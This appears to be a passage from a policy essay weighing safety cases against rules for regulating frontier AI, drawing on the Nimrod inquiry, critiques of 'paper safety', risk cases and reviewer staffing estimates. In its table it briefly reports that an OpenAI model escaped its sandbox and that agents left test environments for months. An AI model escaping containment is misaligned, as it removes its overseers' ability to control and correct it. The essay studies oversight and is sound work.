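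Haddon-Cave shares much of this concern. He complains that safety cases argue that a platform is safe instead of examining why its hazards might make it unsafe. He has a similar worry about GSN diagrams, in which the author starts from the conclusion and works down. He still calls safety cases "invaluable" if used properly, and recommends that the Ministry of Defence keep them.

Kelly and his York colleague John McDermid advised that a safety case should argue "the risks are controlled" instead of "the system is safe", and indicate where more work is needed. An author can then report an open hazard without appearing to have failed. Kelly also wanted somebody to challenge the assumptions, and thought this skill was often missing. Bloomfield and Rushby's defeaters, which are recorded reasons for doubt, give that person something specific to do.

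Feakins and colleagues describe "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that confirms what people already believe. They attribute it to doing safety cases incorrectly, and say the argument should reflect risk management done throughout development. The Nimrod safety case was a bad example of the method because it was written decades after the aircraft was designed. McDermid and Kelly had advised against reconstructing, years later, a case that engineers should have written during development.

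But if every failure counts as a misuse of the method, no accident can be evidence against the method. A regulator needs to know how often companies under ordinary pressure from deadlines and customers misuse it.

Leveson's criticism is a good reason to put people who are looking for danger in charge of the search for hazards, but a weaker reason to do without the argument. Somebody still has to decide when the search has gone far enough and whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and reviewers can't challenge the reasons for those decisions unless they are written down.

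### How little anyone knows about effectiveness

Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, citing a 2021 paper by Ibrahim Habli and others. They also cite Rinehart and others (2017), who found that practitioners mostly consider safety cases effective. That opinion deserves some weight, because practitioners see mistakes that never become accidents. But people who have built careers on a method may overrate it, and they rarely see what would have happened without it.

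Counting accidents would take far too long to show whether safety cases work. In a hypothetical comparison, 320 oil installations have safety cases and another 320 don't. Each installation without a safety case has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a major accident every year, and having one halves that chance. Over ten years, researchers would expect about three accidents in the group without safety cases and one or two in the group with them, a difference that could easily be due to luck. They would need about 140 years of data for an 80% chance of detecting the effect with the usual statistical test.

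Testing the reviewers would be much quicker. Researchers could plant ten mistakes in a finished AI safety case, such as a missing hazard, an open item marked as closed or a test result from the wrong model, and compare how many each reviewer found in a week. The planted mistakes would probably be easier to imagine than the worst real ones, so a good score would prove little, but a bad score would be a serious warning. A regulator could have that warning before relying on safety cases for any decision.

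### Greenblatt's objection

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, thinks that writing a safety case would harm researchers' thinking because it makes them defend a model. He would prefer them to focus on collecting evidence about its risks. He also doubts that companies would voluntarily slow down if they could not write a convincing case. Researchers at such a company might then spend months arguing for a decision that managers had already made.

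Feakins and colleagues reply that the purpose of a safety case is to collect evidence about risk throughout development. They see Greenblatt's argument as an established criticism of paper safety that applies to much of the recent work on AI. A team that starts its safety case before training and records each hazard as it appears is less likely to be searching for reassuring test results the week before release.

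Collecting evidence early answers the complaint about timing better than the complaint about motive. BAE Systems recorded H73 as open well before the accident, but the record didn't help because the people who received it wanted to finish. The same could happen at an AI company that collected evidence from the first day of training. The company could reduce the problem by having different people collect the evidence and write the argument, and by deciding in advance which results would stop the release. To release a model that scored above the agreed limit, it would then have to explain why it changed the limit, which is harder than explaining away the score.

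Feakins and colleagues also criticise a paper by Bowen and others, who wrote that under a 1997 British defence standard, evaluators only have to confirm a single compelling safety case, after which "testing can stop". Feakins and colleagues call this close to a straw man, because the armed forces keep reassessing equipment until they retire it. They are right about what should happen, but Haddon-Cave found that military safety cases often sat unused once written, so Bowen and others' description was not far from what happened in practice.

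### Risk cases and what the ministry rejected

Clymer and colleagues suggest that regulators review each safety case alongside a "risk case", an opposing argument that the system is dangerous. Feakins and colleagues object that authorities such as the Ministry of Defence have considered and rejected risk cases. They add that risk cases were originally meant to replace safety cases rather than accompany them.

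The rejection they have in mind seems to be the ministry's response to the Nimrod inquiry, but that response concerned a different proposal. Haddon-Cave wanted to rename safety cases "Risk Cases" to remind people that their purpose was to manage risk, not to assume safety. He defined a risk case as "reasonable confirmation that risks are managed to ALARP". It would have been a shorter document, written within the armed forces with help from the people who fly and maintain the aircraft, and with nobody arguing the other side.

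Ministers accepted 80 of the inquiry's 84 recommendations, according to slides from the Military Aviation Authority (2014), the regulator that Britain's government set up after the inquiry. The change of name was one of the four they rejected, but they kept much of the substance. According to the MAA External Audit Panel's *MAA Progress Against Haddon-Cave Recommendations*, the government promised requirements for "platform risk cases" in 2009, and by 2012 the authority had published them under the name "safety cases".

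According to the same audit, Haddon-Cave wanted the regulator to own each risk case, but the government agreed only in principle. It set up a system in which the regulator audits safety cases that others write and maintain. This is probably better, since a regulator that owned the case would have to review its own work.

None of this counts for or against Clymer and colleagues' proposal, because the ministry was not considering opposing arguments. Feakins and colleagues are right that the original paper says little about how risk cases would work.

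Nimrod gives some idea of what an opponent could add. Someone whose job was to argue that the aircraft was unsafe would probably have started with the open hazards, and would have had no reason to accept a handover presentation. But they would have needed the hazard log itself, because BAE Systems did not volunteer how much of its analysis was unfinished. Without the log, their argument would have been weak, and so would an AI risk case whose author could read only what the developer chose to put in the safety case.

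The developer should also have to answer each serious objection in writing before the decision. Otherwise the decision maker receives two confident documents and may believe the better writer. A critic who gets credit for the number of objections might raise 200 small ones and make the important one hard to find, so it would be better to limit the risk case to the few most likely to change the decision. OpenAI's dissent reports come close to this. But two opposing authors may still overlook the same hazard.

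### Safety cases or rules in 2026

A regulator could avoid some of these problems by telling developers exactly what to do. Buhl and colleagues compare that approach with safety cases. Under specific rules, developers have little incentive to invent safety practices beyond the required ones, whereas a safety case lets them use a better method as soon as they have it. Rules are usually cheaper for a developer to follow and give it more legal certainty, but a badly written rule can impose costs without any benefit.

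On other points, either rules or safety cases could prove better. Companies can exploit loopholes in rules and lobby officials while the rules are being drafted. With safety cases, they can get a weak case past a reviewer or gain undue favours from officials who have to use their judgement. Safety cases may also leave a regulator dependent on companies for knowledge of what works. Buhl and colleagues suggest that regulators publish their guidance, explain individual decisions and submit to audits, which would make the reviews easier to scrutinise.

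A 2024 paper identifies several conditions that would make safety cases preferable to rules and assesses how likely each was to apply to frontier AI. Most of these conditions hold at least as well in late 2026 as they did then.

| Condition | Judgement in 2024 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts cannot say which precise rules would work | Likely | Europe's first AI Act standard appeared only in July, and technical standards for general-purpose models have not begun |
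| Developers know much more than regulators | Likely | OpenAI's persistent model escaped its sandbox while only people inside the company had access |
| The activity is very risky | Possible | More plausible, after months of incidents in which agents left test environments |
| There are few developers | Likely, though it might not last | At least 12 companies had safety frameworks by November 2025 |
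| Developers can afford the cost | Likely | Still true of companies that can pay to train frontier models |

The first two conditions also make review harder. A regulator that doesn't know enough to write a good rule about sandboxes may also be unable to recognize a bad argument about one. Before July, it might have found it quite persuasive that earlier models had given up when the sandbox blocked them.

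Buhl and colleagues don't count a regulator's capacity in favour of either rules or safety cases, because rules require expertise when officials write them and safety cases require it at every review. But officials can take a year to write a rule, with outside help, while the reviewer of an AI safety case has only the time before the release. This is another reason to use rules where the risk is well understood, so that a regulator with few experts can save their time for arguments that no rule can settle.

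Regulators could also begin by requiring safety cases without having the power to block a release, as Buhl and colleagues suggest. Officials would learn what good cases look like, and a court or regulator could later use a safety case to judge whether a developer had been negligent. But the Nimrod's safety case was also required, and hardly anyone had to read it. An information-only scheme should at least require the regulator to send written questions and the company to answer them.

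Buhl and colleagues want developers to start writing safety cases now, because practice will improve the method. They also warn decision makers not to rely on early ones. They say the use of safety cases "may be inadvisable" if nobody solves the problems with method and review.

### Who would review the cases, and how many people it would take

A developer's own staff could review its safety cases if they were separate from the people who wrote them. So could private assessors, such as Apollo Research or METR, or a government body. QinetiQ was independent in that it was a separate company, but it was advising the project team that wanted the work signed off. A regulator could remove one incentive for assessors to please the developer by collecting a fee from the developer and choosing the assessor itself. It could also require every reviewer to list what they had read and which results they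 had reproduced.

Nobody has published a reliable estimate of the staff needed to review frontier AI safety cases. Apollo's agreement with OpenAI gives a rough starting point. Six people will spend four months on four claims about subversion, which comes to 24 person-months for one hazard. If each of the four compulsory risks in the EU's code took as much work, one model would require 96 person-months, or eight person-years. Twelve developers with three important new models a year each would then keep

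12 × 3 × 8 = 288 reviewers

busy full-time. If each reviewer charged for 1,600 hours a year at HSE's offshore rate of £332, the total would be about £153 million, or £13 million for each developer. Companies that train frontier models could pay that. It would be harder to find 288 qualified people, because so many of them already work for the companies under review.

The estimate could easily be several times too high or too low. Apollo will be investigating as well as reading a finished argument, and reviewers who sample a case, as ONR's inspectors do, need less time. Reviewers could also examine one model a year in full for each developer and spend a quarter of the effort on each of the other two, which would halve the number to 144. But the Nimrod's refuelling equipment was also a change to an aircraft people already trusted, and a reviewer who looks only at what is new can miss a danger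 created by a new part and an old one together.

Time may be scarcer than staff. If a developer releases a new model every six weeks, it would release four more during a review as long as the 180 days for a new offshore platform, and two more during even a four-month review. Reviewers could do some of the work earlier, reading the hazard log while the model is being trained and testing the safeguards while only the company's staff are using it. The developer could then release the model to a small group until the review was complete.

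Companies also choose the interval between releases, and they keep it short partly because nobody makes them wait. If a law required acceptance before release, the interval would get longer. Companies might then save up improvements for fewer, larger releases, so each model would differ more from the last one reviewers examined.

A new regulator with 30 reviewers could complete fewer than four reviews a year if each took eight person-years. It would make sense to review the models that differ most from their predecessors or have the most freedom to act. For the rest, the regulator should say publicly that nobody has reviewed the safety case, instead of signing 36 documents that its staff have not had time to read.
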